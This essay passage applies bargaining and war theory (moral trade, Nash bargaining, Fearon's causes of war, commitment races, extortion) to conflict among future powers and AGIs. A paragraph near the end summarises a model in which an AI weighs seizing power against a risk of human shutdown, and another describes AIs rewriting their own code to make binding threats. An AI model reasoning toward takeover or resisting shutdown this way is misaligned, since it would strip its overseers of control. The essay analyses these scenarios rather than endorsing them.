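Both donors can still prefer the deal if they disagree somewhat about which campaign is more effective. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each then values the original pair of donations at a net $500 to their own side, while the deal gives Oxfam $2,000. Each prefers the deal as long as a dollar to Oxfam is worth more than 25 cents to their campaign.

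In both examples, both parties prefer one of the options to the default, which is what happens if they make no deal. Sometimes no single option is better than the default for both. Two friends might achieve far more by working together on one project than by working separately, but each might think the other's project is so much less valuable that joining it would be slightly worse than working alone. Ord suggests that they could flip a coin to choose the project, or that the friend whose project is chosen could redirect some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers.

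Tomasik applies similar reasoning to actors competing for control of the future. A linear actor with a 30% chance of winning everything can trade as if it already owned 30% of everything. For example, one side might want planets for their iron while the other wants stars for their energy. Actors with saturating preferences also benefit from the certainty of a guaranteed deal, which works like insurance. An egoist who only wants one immortal copy of herself, with a one-in-a-million chance of winning the universe, would trade that chance for a small house and a reliable computer.

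### When the two sides want different things

Suppose two actors are dividing the universe. Each values the whole at 100 points if it can use everything as it likes, and values the other's use of resources at zero.

| | Milky Way | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| **A's points** | 90 | 10 |
| **B's points** | 1 | 99 |

If each takes half of the Milky Way and half of everything else, A gets 45 + 5 = 50 and B gets 0.5 + 49.5 = 50. If A instead takes the whole Milky Way and B takes everything else, A gets 90 and B gets 99. Both nearly double their payoff without producing new resources or changing their values.

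Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar division to show how people with common-sense values could share the universe with total utilitarians. The two groups could also trade because one is more patient or more willing to take risks, such as claiming a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Investors today often trade because they have different expectations, but this reason for trade may become less important, since superintelligent advice could bring their expectations closer together.

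### When both sides want the same thing

Now suppose A and B are both linear and both give the Milky Way 90 points and everything else 10. If A takes the Milky Way and B takes the rest, they get 90 and 10. An even split gives them 50 each. Every division totals 100 points, so whatever one side gains the other loses. They may still prefer a peaceful split to a war that would destroy some of the resources, but once they are at peace, no trade can benefit both.

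To do better, they need what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good, a single use of resources that serves both views. For example, one side might care only about bliss and the other only about wisdom. If devoting everything to a society of very blissful and very wise people achieved 80% of the greatest possible bliss and 70% of the greatest possible wisdom, both sides would do better than with an equal split, which would give each 50%. If it achieved only 45% of each, both would do better with the split. With equal shares, both sides gain from a hybrid only if it gives each more than half of the most it could get.

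When shares are unequal, each side compares the hybrid with what it already has. Tomasik describes a contest between an actor that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples, where the first is twice as powerful. They might split the resources two-thirds to one-third. But suppose staples can be designed to hold paperclips inside, and making them yields 30% as many paperclips as using the same resources for paperclips alone. The staple maker can offer to use this design in return for 40% of the resources. If all the resources would make 100 units of either product, the staple maker then gets 40 units instead of 33. The paperclip maker gets 72 instead of 67, with 60 from its own resources and 12 from inside the staples.

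Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there will often be good hybrids between linear views. Each view's best use of resources is likely to be very specific, and a compromise between two such designs could be poor by both views' standards. More optimisation makes this worse. Better health serves both hedonists and preference theorists, but the uniform bliss that hedonists might optimise for leaves few preferences to satisfy. Still, nobody has explored the range of possible hybrids, and superintelligent designers might find some that humans would not think of.

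### What changes with more parties

Even a perfect hybrid only doubles what each of two parties gets from an even split, but the possible gains are much larger with many parties. If *n* parties have equal shares and all value some shared use of resources at a fraction *h* of their own best use, switching everything to it multiplies each party's payoff by *n* × *h*. The switch is worthwhile if *h* is above 1/*n*, so with a million parties, each needs to value the shared use at just over a millionth of its own best use.

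Forethought's example has a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of their own simulated copies at, say, 1,000 points, a galaxy of flourishing civilisations at 1 point, and a galaxy of other people's copies at nothing. If everyone acts alone, they fill their galaxies with their own copies and get 1,000 points each. If everyone switches to flourishing civilisations, they get a million points each, because each person values all million galaxies.

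However, this is a prisoner's dilemma with a million players. Someone who keeps making copies while everyone else switches gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999 points, more than the million they would get by switching. Governments usually solve such problems through taxation, and the essay favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. The essay describes an earlier hope that voluntary contracts would be enough, but says free-riding now seems surprisingly hard to prevent. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they had no reason to pay for it.

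The argument is less helpful for a world of a few great powers. With five equal powers that each act like a single person, it works only if every power values the shared good at more than a fifth of its own best use. The result also depends on people's preferences, since some people might always spend a fixed fraction of their budget on shared goods and would not spend more if those goods became effectively cheaper. A goal that everyone shares could still be worthless or bad.

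### Choosing one deal

Both sides often prefer any of several deals to no deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal.

In one version of Tomasik's example of a dispute between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning outright. If they fight, the expected payoffs are 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists. Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists get *W*, the most the ecologists can get is 100 − *W*²/100.

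| Welfarists | Ecologists | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 93.2 | 6 × 13.2 = 79 |
| 30 | 91.0 | 10 × 11.0 = 110 |
| 34 | 88.4 | 14 × 8.4 = 118 |
| 40 | 84.0 | 20 × 4.0 = 80 |

The product is highest when the welfarists get about 33 and the ecologists about 89. Both do better than they would expect from fighting, but the ecologists get far more because they would probably win a fight.

The same is true in the Milky Way example. With even odds in a fight, the Nash solution is the simple trade, 90 for A and 99 for B. If A had a 95% chance of winning everything, it would turn that trade down, since it could expect 95 from fighting. The Nash solution then gives A the Milky Way and about 72% of everything else, for payoffs of 97 and 27. B loses most of what it had under the simple trade but still gets much more than the 5 it could expect from a fight.

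*Gains from trade*, an online essay on bargaining, objects that multiplying two sides' payoffs has no intrinsic meaning. The main alternative it discusses, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. According to the essay, this is fairer but generally lowers expected payoffs. In the Milky Way example with even odds, it would raise A's payoff from 90 to about 90.5 points and lower B's from 99 to about 94.5.

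Both solutions require a clear default. If each side can walk away with what it owns, the default is obvious. If one side can make the default worse for the other, it can demand a better deal, which is why threats are the main danger to trade.

MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that people who bargain before they are rich might get most of what they want from goods that saturate quickly. The model person above, for example, would be fairly content with $400 of basics. Once people are very rich, they bargain over their linear preferences, which are much harder to satisfy together. MacAskill adds that people do not yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they may agree more readily now on a fair process for deciding. These are both reasons to bargain early, though an early deal helps only if people keep to it after they become rich.

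### Building a joint successor

Actors could also combine their goals. Wei Dai (2008), a computer engineer who writes about AI, compared trading with merging in *trade or merge?*, a message to an internet mailing list. Two companies that cooperate by trading must bargain and enforce contracts, and they can miss good deals because each side knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that the people running the company serve its owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could build a third AI to pursue both their goals.

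The two AIs would need to choose their successor's goal carefully. Suppose the paperclip maker is twice as powerful as the staple maker, and the successor maximises twice the number of paperclips plus the number of staples. If both take the same resources to make, it will produce no staples at all, because each paperclip adds twice as much to the total. If it instead maximises the square of the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of staples, it will use two-thirds of the resources for paperclips and one-third for staples. This is a version of the Nash bargaining solution that allows for unequal power.

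*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) raised a further difficulty two months later. Two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory might agree to merge into an irrational AI but not into a rational one. For example, suppose two equally powerful AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, share a factory that can make only one of the two, forever. A coin flip seems fair, and it has a higher Nash product than certain victory for one side, since half a chance each gives ½ × ½ = ¼, while certain victory gives 1 × 0 = 0. But a merged AI that strictly preferred the coin flip to either result would violate standard decision theory, in which a lottery can never be better than its best prize.

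An AI would also want to check that the successor had the agreed goal before handing over its resources. This would be very hard with today's neural networks, because nobody can yet reliably read a network's goals from its internal workings. If all the major powers merged in this way, they would create a singleton by consent, and the world would no longer be multipolar.

### What trade needs

Trade requires each side to be secure in what it holds. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage can take what it would otherwise have to trade for. A linear actor in that position would have little reason to give anything in return unless it also cared about others or about keeping its promises.

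The parties also need to be able to rely on their agreements, and rivals sometimes fight because they cannot. Ord separates two kinds of trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, and she could ask him to deposit money that he would forfeit if he cheated. She also needs to know that he would not have stopped anyway, which no contract can guarantee. A market in moral trades could make this harder to know, because people who do not care about animals might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts much more reliable and deals much cheaper to arrange, but more reliable contracts would help only with the first kind of trust.

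Some people refuse even reliable deals. Tomasik notes that when people regard a value as sacred, offering them money to give it up can make them less willing to compromise. They are more open to exchanging one sacred value for another.

Finally, the rules must allow people to buy things that others dislike or do not value. Under majority rule, the majority can ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority. MacAskill gives the example that most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelics. A similar ban on some unfamiliar kind of mind or experience could rule out almost everything a minority hoped to achieve. But complete freedom to trade would also cause problems, because a deal that pleases both parties can horrify everyone else.

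Even if all these conditions hold, trade helps some views far more than others. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse suggests that people could secure a future they would consider great if giving them what they want takes little from other value systems. A group that wants one peaceful galaxy can probably get it through trade. But a linear actor and its linear rivals all want every galaxy, so without a hybrid good or some difference in which galaxies they prefer, the actor will end up with roughly the share it started with.

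That makes the starting shares important. Today, the few people who care what happens on a cosmic scale are unusually likely to be altruists, but as everyone grows richer, many others may develop linear preferences too. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand is an altruist when bargaining takes place, about one in a hundred people with approximately linear preferences will be an altruist.

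## Why rivals fight when both would gain from peace

Trade starts from what each side already holds, and rivals may fight over that first. Yet war destroys some of what they are fighting over, so there is usually a peaceful division that would leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is why rivals fight anyway. He argues that an explanation has to show what stopped the two sides from agreeing beforehand on a division they both preferred, not just that each expected to gain from fighting. Fearon thinks that irrational leaders and leaders who leave the losses of war to others both matter in practice, but he sets them aside to ask why even states that weigh those losses carefully sometimes fight.

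### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute 100 units. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all 100, and each loses 10 units whoever wins. Each can therefore expect 50 − 10 = 40 units from war and would prefer any peaceful division that gives it more than 40. Both are better off with peace if A gets between 40 and 60 units and B gets the rest.

Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 100. If A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B, both prefer peace to war under any deal that gives A between 100*p* − *c*A and 100*p* + *c*B. The width of this bargaining range is the total cost of war. If A becomes stronger, the range shifts in A's favor but stays the same width. For example, if war would cost each side 10, the range is 40 to 60 at even odds and 70 to 90 when A has an 80% chance of winning. More destructive weapons widen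 the range, while weapons that can win a war with little damage narrow it.

A dislike of risk widens the range further. Under the saturating payoff *R*/(*R* + 1) from the previous section, an even chance of getting either the 80 units that survive a war or nothing is worth ½ × 80/81, or about 0.49. An actor would get the same payoff from just under 1 unit for certain, so two evenly matched actors with this payoff would accept almost any division rather than fight.

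### How the range depends on values

Fearon's actors are indifferent to each other. Adding the regard weight *w* to his model is our own extension, not a published result.

If A gets *x* units in peace, its payoff is *x* + *w*(100 − *x*). If it fights, its expected payoff is (100*p* − *c*A) + *w*(100(1 − *p*) − *c*B). Peace is better for A when

*x* > 100*p* − (*c*A + *w* × *c*B)/(1 − *w*).

The same steps for B give

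*x* < 100*p* + (*c*B + *w* × *c*A)/(1 − *w*).

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the width of the range:

(*c*A + *c*B) × (1 + *w*)/(1 − *w*).

The top of the fraction grows with *w* because actors who care about each other also mind each other's losses. The bottom shrinks because they care less about who gets what. With even odds and costs of 10 each, the range is:

| Regard weight of both | Least A accepts | Most B lets A have | Width |
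|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| *w* = 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| *w* = −0.5 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 6.7 |
| *w* = −1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Above *w* = ⅔, both sides prefer every possible division to war. Doubling the cost of war doubles the width of the range of divisions both sides prefer to war, except at a weight of −1, where there is no such range. If A is fully opposed and B is indifferent, the range runs from 50 to 60, but all of it favours A.

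### Private information and bluffing

When the range is wide, the two sides can misjudge their chances and still find a division both accept. If two indifferent actors each think they have a 65% chance of winning, each insists on at least 65 − 10 = 55 units, and no division of 100 units gives both that much. The widths in the table show how far the two sides' estimates of A's chance can differ before the range disappears. Indifferent actors can differ by 20 percentage points, actors with *w* = 0.5 by 60, and actors with *w* = −0.5 by less than 7.

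Rational rivals could in principle share what they know and agree on one estimate. Fearon's first explanation for why they still fight is that each side has private information and a reason to bluff about it. Suppose A and B agree that each has an even chance of winning a war, but A does not know how much the war would harm B. There is a 60% chance that the harm to B would be 30 units and a 40% chance that it would be only 10. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

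- If A demands 60 units, B accepts whatever its costs are, and A gets 60.
- If A demands 80, B accepts only if its costs are 30. A gets 80 with probability 0.6 and fights with probability 0.4, for an expected 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64.

A does better with the larger demand, although it brings a 40% risk of a war that both sides would rather avoid. B cannot remove the risk by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say so whether or not it was true. Fearon proves that announcements with no consequences of their own change neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose its demands at random. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, are more believable, but often only because they make war more likely.

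The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how this can happen. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the two armies, but Russia would not have believed its claims, and revealing its war plans would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

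Fearon is cautious about how many wars private information about military strength explains. If it were often important, leaders should become less confident of winning when a rival refuses to back down. He knew of no clear case in the diplomatic records of leaders reasoning this way, although they often revise their views of a rival's willingness to fight.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that private information doesn't explain long wars well, since both sides know each other well after a few years of fighting. Nor does it explain the lead-up to the Second World War well. British leaders became more willing to fight as they grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, because they concluded that no concession they could accept would satisfy him.

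### Goods that cannot be shared

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war but doubts that it often does, because one side can usually pay the other or offer something else in return. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate building contracts among families.

Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A and B fight at even odds over a holy site worth 100 units, each expects 40 after losses from the fighting. A coin flip gives each an expected 50. But the loser of the flip gets nothing by accepting the result and still expects 40 from fighting, so it has reason to fight unless something binds it to accept.

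The same applies to actors who like risk. Suppose two actors value resources in proportion to the square of the amount, and a war would leave 80 units for the winner. Each expects a value of ½ × 80² = 3,200 from fighting and would need about 57 units to do as well in peace, so no division of the 100 units satisfies both. A coin flip for all 100 units gives each an expected value of ½ × 100² = 5,000, but again only if the loser accepts the result.

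### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a promise of peace, and the victim of a broken promise gets no chance to retaliate. (*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives pairs of language models much the same choice.)

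A large advantage from striking first can lead states to fight even when both would gain from peace. Suppose two states are dividing 100 units, whichever attacks first has a 60% chance of winning them all, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. Each can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from a surprise attack, so only an even split removes the temptation to attack, and if the advantage were any larger, no split would.

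An offensive weapon may instead make war less attractive to states that mainly want to survive, if it makes total victory and total defeat more likely but gives no advantage to the side that strikes first. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace on their own. He writes that even in July 1914, leaders became concerned about them only late in the crisis. He thinks it more likely that these advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides prefer to war and make other problems harder to overcome.

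A similar problem arises when the prize is a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, largely because Finnish leaders expected him to use the gain to press for more. The Winter War followed. Advanced computer chips pose the same problem today, because a rival that receives them in a settlement can use them to become stronger.

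### Preventive war

A state may also attack because its rival is growing stronger. The rival would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it will have reason to break that promise once it is strong.

A repeated version of the model shows how large the change must be. Suppose A and B divide 100 units every year, and both value a unit next year at a fraction *δ* of a unit this year. A has a 50% chance of winning a war now, and from next year its chance will be higher by *Δ*. The winner of a war takes all 100 units each year from then on, and each side loses 10 units once if they fight.

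If *δ* is 0.95, 100 units a year forever are worth 100/(1 − 0.95) = 2,000. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 54%.

- If B attacks now, it can expect half of 2,000, minus 10, which is 990.
- If B waits, A can give it at most all 100 units this year. Next year A could get 54% of 2,000, minus 10, by fighting, so it will not settle for less than 1,070. That leaves at most 930 for B, worth 0.95 × 930 = 883.5 today. B's total is 983.5.

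B attacks, even though A will gain only four percentage points. In general, B attacks if

*Δ* > (1 − *δ*)(*p* + *c*B + *δ* × *c*A)/*δ*,

where *p* is A's present chance of winning and the costs are fractions of one year's total. In this example, the threshold is about 3.7 percentage points. As *δ* approaches 1, the threshold falls towards zero, because A has only one year in which to compensate B for a loss that lasts forever.

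The result depends on whether the loss from war is one-time or permanent. In the example, the loss happens once, so it looks tiny next to an endless stream of benefits. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that fighting permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits. For very patient states, the threshold is then *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the benefits.

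| *δ* | Shift needed if war costs each side 10 units once | Shift needed if war destroys a fifth of every year's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17 points | 44 points |
| 0.95 | 3.7 points | 29 points |
| 0.99 | 0.7 points | 26 points |

All these figures assume that A, once it is stronger, takes only what it could get by fighting and leaves B the rest. In Fearon's version, the stronger A leaves B only what B could get by fighting. By the same arithmetic, at *δ* = 0.95, B then attacks over a shift of about four points even if war does lasting damage. Small shifts are therefore dangerous when war does little lasting damage or when the rising power will leave its rival no more than the rival could get by fighting.

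Values matter here as they did before. If both sides have regard weight *w*, our extension multiplies Powell's threshold for very patient states by (1 + *w*)/(1 − *w*). When war destroys a fifth of the total, *w* = −0.5 lowers the threshold from 25 points to about 8. At *w* = 0.5 it rises to 75, and a shift that large is impossible from even odds.

The declining state in these models attacks because it dislikes the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. Better information would not prevent the attack, since both sides already agree about their strength. In 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise not to. Fearon thinks this fear probably made Germany much more willing to risk war. He does not think it caused the war by itself, because Germany seems to have hoped at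 first that Russia would back down.

Rivals can also fight because armed peace is too expensive. Suppose two equal states each get 50 units a year and spend 15 of them on deterring the other, which leaves 35. If they fight a war that each is equally likely to win and that destroys a fifth of the total, the winner gets 80 units a year. Assuming the winner no longer needs an army, each state can expect an average of 40 from war, which is more than the 35 it gets from armed peace. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Mutual disarmament would be better than either war or armed peace, but each side would have to trust the other not to rearm.

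Divisions within a state can cause war even if the state as a whole would lose by it. In an example based on Powell's model, the ruling faction gets 80% of the state's resources while it holds power and 20% if it loses power. If the state accepts 50 units in peace, the faction has an even chance of staying in power, so it expects 25 units. War gives the state an even chance of winning 80 units. If victory would also guarantee that the faction stays in power, it would keep 80% of those units, so it expects 32 from fighting (½ × 80% × 80). The state would need 64 units in peace for the faction to do as well, but its rival will give up at most 60.

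Even together, these mechanisms do not predict individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The commitment theory also does not easily explain how fighting makes peace possible again unless it destroys one side, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) find existing versions of the theory incomplete.

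### What faster technology does

In Powell's argument, peace depends on how far power shifts between one chance to bargain and the next. Suppose again that *δ* is 0.95 and that each side loses 10 units once if they fight. If A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70% in ten yearly steps of two points, peace is possible, because A can compensate B at every step. If it rises by the same 20 points in a single year, B attacks. Technology that advances ten times faster can compress the ten-year shift into one year and so lead B to attack.

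Bargaining might also speed up. If A and B could renegotiate every month, they could absorb a shift of about 1.2 points a month, or 15 a year, instead of 3.7 a year. This would help with steady growth but not with a sudden breakthrough.

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build superintelligence, and concludes that private information and, above all, commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one of them succeeds. Superintelligence could produce a far larger shift in power than any in the table, and a rival would have little reason to trust promises about how its owner would use it. But the rival would attack only if it saw the shift coming and could stop it without unacceptable losses.

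The rising power can also reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. A state that leads in AI could similarly share access to its systems, but it would need to share enough to reduce the shift in power, and in a way it could not later reverse.

### Which causes advanced AI would remove

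AI systems may be able to inspect one another and make binding commitments in ways that states cannot. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks whether these abilities would be enough to prevent costly wars between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). The essay is part of a series introduced by *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022).

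Clifton traces costly conflict between rational actors to private information, an inability to commit, and miscoordination. He believes this list is complete apart from a few implausible cases, but his argument for this is informal.

Private information looks like the easiest of these causes to reduce. Two AIs could each give the other a copy of itself to study. If strength is easy to prove, the strongest actors will prove theirs to get a better deal. Anyone who stays silent will then look weaker, so the next strongest will prove theirs too, and so on.

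This process can fail when proving strength would also expose a weakness, as it would have for Japan in 1904. Clifton suggests that copies of the two AIs could examine everything in private and report back only what the sides need to reach a bargain, such as each side's chance of winning. Alternatively, one side could reveal its secrets only after the other has committed not to exploit them. He cites his work with DiGiovanni, which found that if agents can make such conditional disclosures and commitments, an efficient equilibrium is always available to them, though they may not choose it.

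These schemes still rely on commitments. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but inspecting it already gives the buyer the information. The paper predicts that this problem will be especially severe among AI agents, which can process and exploit information at scale.

More information can hurt the side that receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games in which an AI knows something useful and wants to help a defender against an attacker. Once the AI has the information, revealing it always helps the defender. But the attacker expects this and changes its plans, which leaves the defender worse off than without the AI. If the AI were committed in advance to silence, the defender would do as well as it would without the AI. The paper proves that such games exist but doesn't show that they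 are common.

Conditional commitments could solve the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Each state's AI could commit to restraint if and only if it verified that the other had made the same commitment. A state that withdrew would then face an armed rival and get a payoff of 2 instead of 3. Similarly, a rising power could bind itself to share its later gains, or two AIs could build a joint successor of the kind Dai proposed.

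Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might still fail to do this. An AI that spends time making itself transparent may fall behind its rivals. Early systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves. And a whole civilisation's willingness to fight may be too complex for anyone to verify, however advanced. He also warns that partial progress could make things worse, since more credible commitments may encourage actors to make more threats.

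His first two reasons are especially worrying because they apply while power is shifting fastest. Transparent AI would also do less to ease rivalries between human-led states. Studying a copy of an AI might show how that AI would behave, but not what a president would do or how many submarines a navy had hidden.

Conflict between humans and an AI raises the same commitment problem. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* models an AI that earns one unit of reward per step, values each step at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% chance per step that humans will shut it down. Cooperation is worth about 50 units to the AI, and a takeover is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses by fighting, so the AI gains from a takeover if it loses less than about 49 units. The paper concludes that peace is unstable whenever the AI loses nothing by fighting, because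 the humans would then have reason to strike first.

That conclusion depends on strong assumptions, including that a takeover always succeeds. The model also leaves out bargaining. If humans could reliably promise not to shut the AI down in return for good behaviour, both sides might prefer that deal to a fight.

Evidence from existing AI agents is limited. Hammond and colleagues include information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust among their seven risk factors for groups of AI agents, which matches Fearon's two main causes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a finding that language-model agents are more inclined than humans to reach agreement, which increases the total gains but may divide them less equally. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tests Fearon's first cause, information asymmetry, more closely. Its agents haggle over sales in which a deal would always benefit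 both, so any failure to agree is a failure of bargaining, and the experimenters vary whether each side knows the other's limit. But haggling over goods has low stakes, and agents that readily agree on a price may behave differently on behalf of powers that fear for their survival.

### Incompatible ideas of a fair deal

Even with full information and unbreakable commitments, two actors can fail to agree because each has committed itself to a different deal. Suppose that in the Milky Way example from the previous section, B insists on its 99 points under the Nash solution, which would leave A with 90. A insists on its 90.5 points under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. No division satisfies both, and if they fight, each can expect at most 50 points. A would then lose more than 40 points over a difference of half a point.

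Rational actors can still end up fighting because each has to choose its commitment without knowing the other's, and holding firm may be worth the risk, as in the game of chicken. Each may also hope that committing first will force the other to adapt, which gives both a reason to rush.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one remedy, which Clifton mentions, of accepting unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and each expects 40 from war. A considers an even split fair, but B demands 55. If A accepts with a probability of just under two-thirds, B's expected payoff is just under ⅔ × 55 + ⅓ × 40 = 50, so B gains nothing by demanding more than half. A expects about 43 units, compared with 40 if it always refused. But they still fight about a third of the time.

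Clifton suggests that actors could also commit in advance to a fallback. If their first commitments clash, they move to a second bargaining process, and if that fails, to a third. He does not prove that this would work, and two actors could choose fallbacks that also clash. He therefore wants developers to advise the people who oversee early AI systems on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage, before any system binds itself to a demand its rivals will never accept.

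## Threats, extortion and actors who want others to lose

An actor can also bargain by making the alternative to a deal worse for the other side. If a collector offers to buy a coin and the owner declines, the owner is no worse off than before. A threatener offers only to refrain from harm that it would have no reason to do without the hope of payment. In Forethought's example, Alice has no interest in mistreating animals until she realises that Bob would pay her not to.

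The same offer can be a trade or a threat, depending on what would have happened without it. If someone already eats meat and accepts money to stop, that is a trade, but if they started eating meat in order to be paid to stop, it is extortion.

### When a threat works

Suppose Alice demands 20 units from Bob. If he refuses, she can mistreat the animals, which costs her 5 units and which Bob minds as much as losing 50. Compared with a world in which she never makes the threat, the results are:

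| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | +20 | −20 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat | −5 | −50 |

Once Bob has refused, Alice would lose 5 units by being cruel and gain nothing, so she backs down. Bob can foresee this, so he refuses.

The threat works only if Bob believes Alice would carry it out. He might believe this because she has bound herself in advance or has a reputation to protect. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile for Alice if it would bring in more than 5 extra units from later victims. Bob does better to pay if he thinks the chance of harm is above 40%. But if paying would attract two more demands of the same size, he would give up 60 units in all, so he would do better to refuse and lose 50.

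In a one-off encounter, two well-informed actors would never reach the last row, because Alice would not bind herself if she knew that Bob would refuse, and Bob would not refuse if he knew that she was bound. They can reach it if they are uncertain, because Alice gains on average by binding herself whenever she thinks Bob is more than 20% likely to pay.

### The race to commit

Bob can protect himself if he commits never to pay, and does so before Alice commits to punishing him. Each therefore wants to commit first, and Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, thinks this race could end in disaster. He describes agents that choose only by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more. When two such agents play chicken, the first to throw its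 steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other will then swerve.

The advantage depends on which actor learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commits first in time. An AI therefore has a reason to commit before it has studied its rivals, when it is least able to tell whether the commitment is wise.

The game of chicken from the first section shows how trying to commit first can leave both sides worse off. Each driver gets 3 if both yield and 0 if they crash. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. Suppose each must decide whether to throw away its steering wheel before seeing what the other has done, and that both will yield if neither does so. Throwing away the wheel is worthwhile only if the chance that the other does the same is below one third. In the symmetric equilibrium, each throws away its wheel with probability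 one third, so they crash one time in nine and each expects about 2.7, instead of the 3 each would get if both kept their wheels.

One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, that some AIs would be harder to retaliate against, and that humans do threaten and fight when there is no authority over them. Another objection is that an AI rash enough to join such a race would be too foolish to be dangerous. He hopes so but would rather not rely on it. He is not certain that the problem is big, and his argument does not show how often the incentive to commit early would outweigh the value of waiting to learn more.

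### What cheaper and larger harm does

Better technology can make harm both cheaper to inflict and much worse. Suppose Alice still demands 20 units:

| | Harm of 50 at a cost of 5 | Harm of 500 at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays if he thinks the chance of harm is above | 40% | 4% |
| Alice gains by binding herself if she thinks the chance that Bob pays is above | 20% | 5% |

Extortion is encouraged when threatened harms become larger and easier to inflict. A victim who faces enormous harm will give in even if the threat is probably a bluff, and a threatener who can inflict that harm easily may find it worthwhile to try even if most victims refuse.

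In chicken, by contrast, a worse crash makes both drivers more cautious, as the first section showed. If a crash gives each driver −10, each throws away its wheel only one time in 13 in equilibrium, and they crash once in 169 encounters instead of once in nine. Compared with both yielding, each driver loses about four times as much in a crash as before, but crashes happen about 19 times less often. This result holds only if the drivers judge each other accurately. If each wrongly believes that the other has only a 5% chance of committing, both commit and crash.

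More reliable commitments can help either the threatener or the target. A threatener can make a threat effective by committing to punish refusal, and the target can make it useless by committing never to give in, provided the threatener learns of this in time. The delay between making a commitment and proving it to the other side is dangerous, because both sides may bind themselves before either learns of the other's commitment.

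### How executed threats could cancel the value of the future

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could remove most of the future's value. Whether that happens depends on how a moral view adds up good and bad. Suppose 1% of 10,000 units of resources is spent on carrying out threats. For saturating values, the table uses the earlier formula *R*/(*R* + 1).

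| How the view counts value | Share of the best possible value left |
|---|---|
| Linear, bads weigh as much as goods | 98% |
| Linear, bads weigh 100 times as much | −1% |
| Saturating, bads subtracted from goods first | Over 99.9% |
| Saturating, bads subtracted first and weigh 100 times as much | Below zero |
| Goods and bads each saturate and count separately | 1% |
| Only goods saturate, and bads count separately | Far below zero |

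On the view in the fifth row, goods can be worth at most 1, and 9,900 units of good are already worth almost that much. But 100 units of bad are worth about −0.99, so they cancel nearly all of that value, and no amount of further good can make up for the loss.

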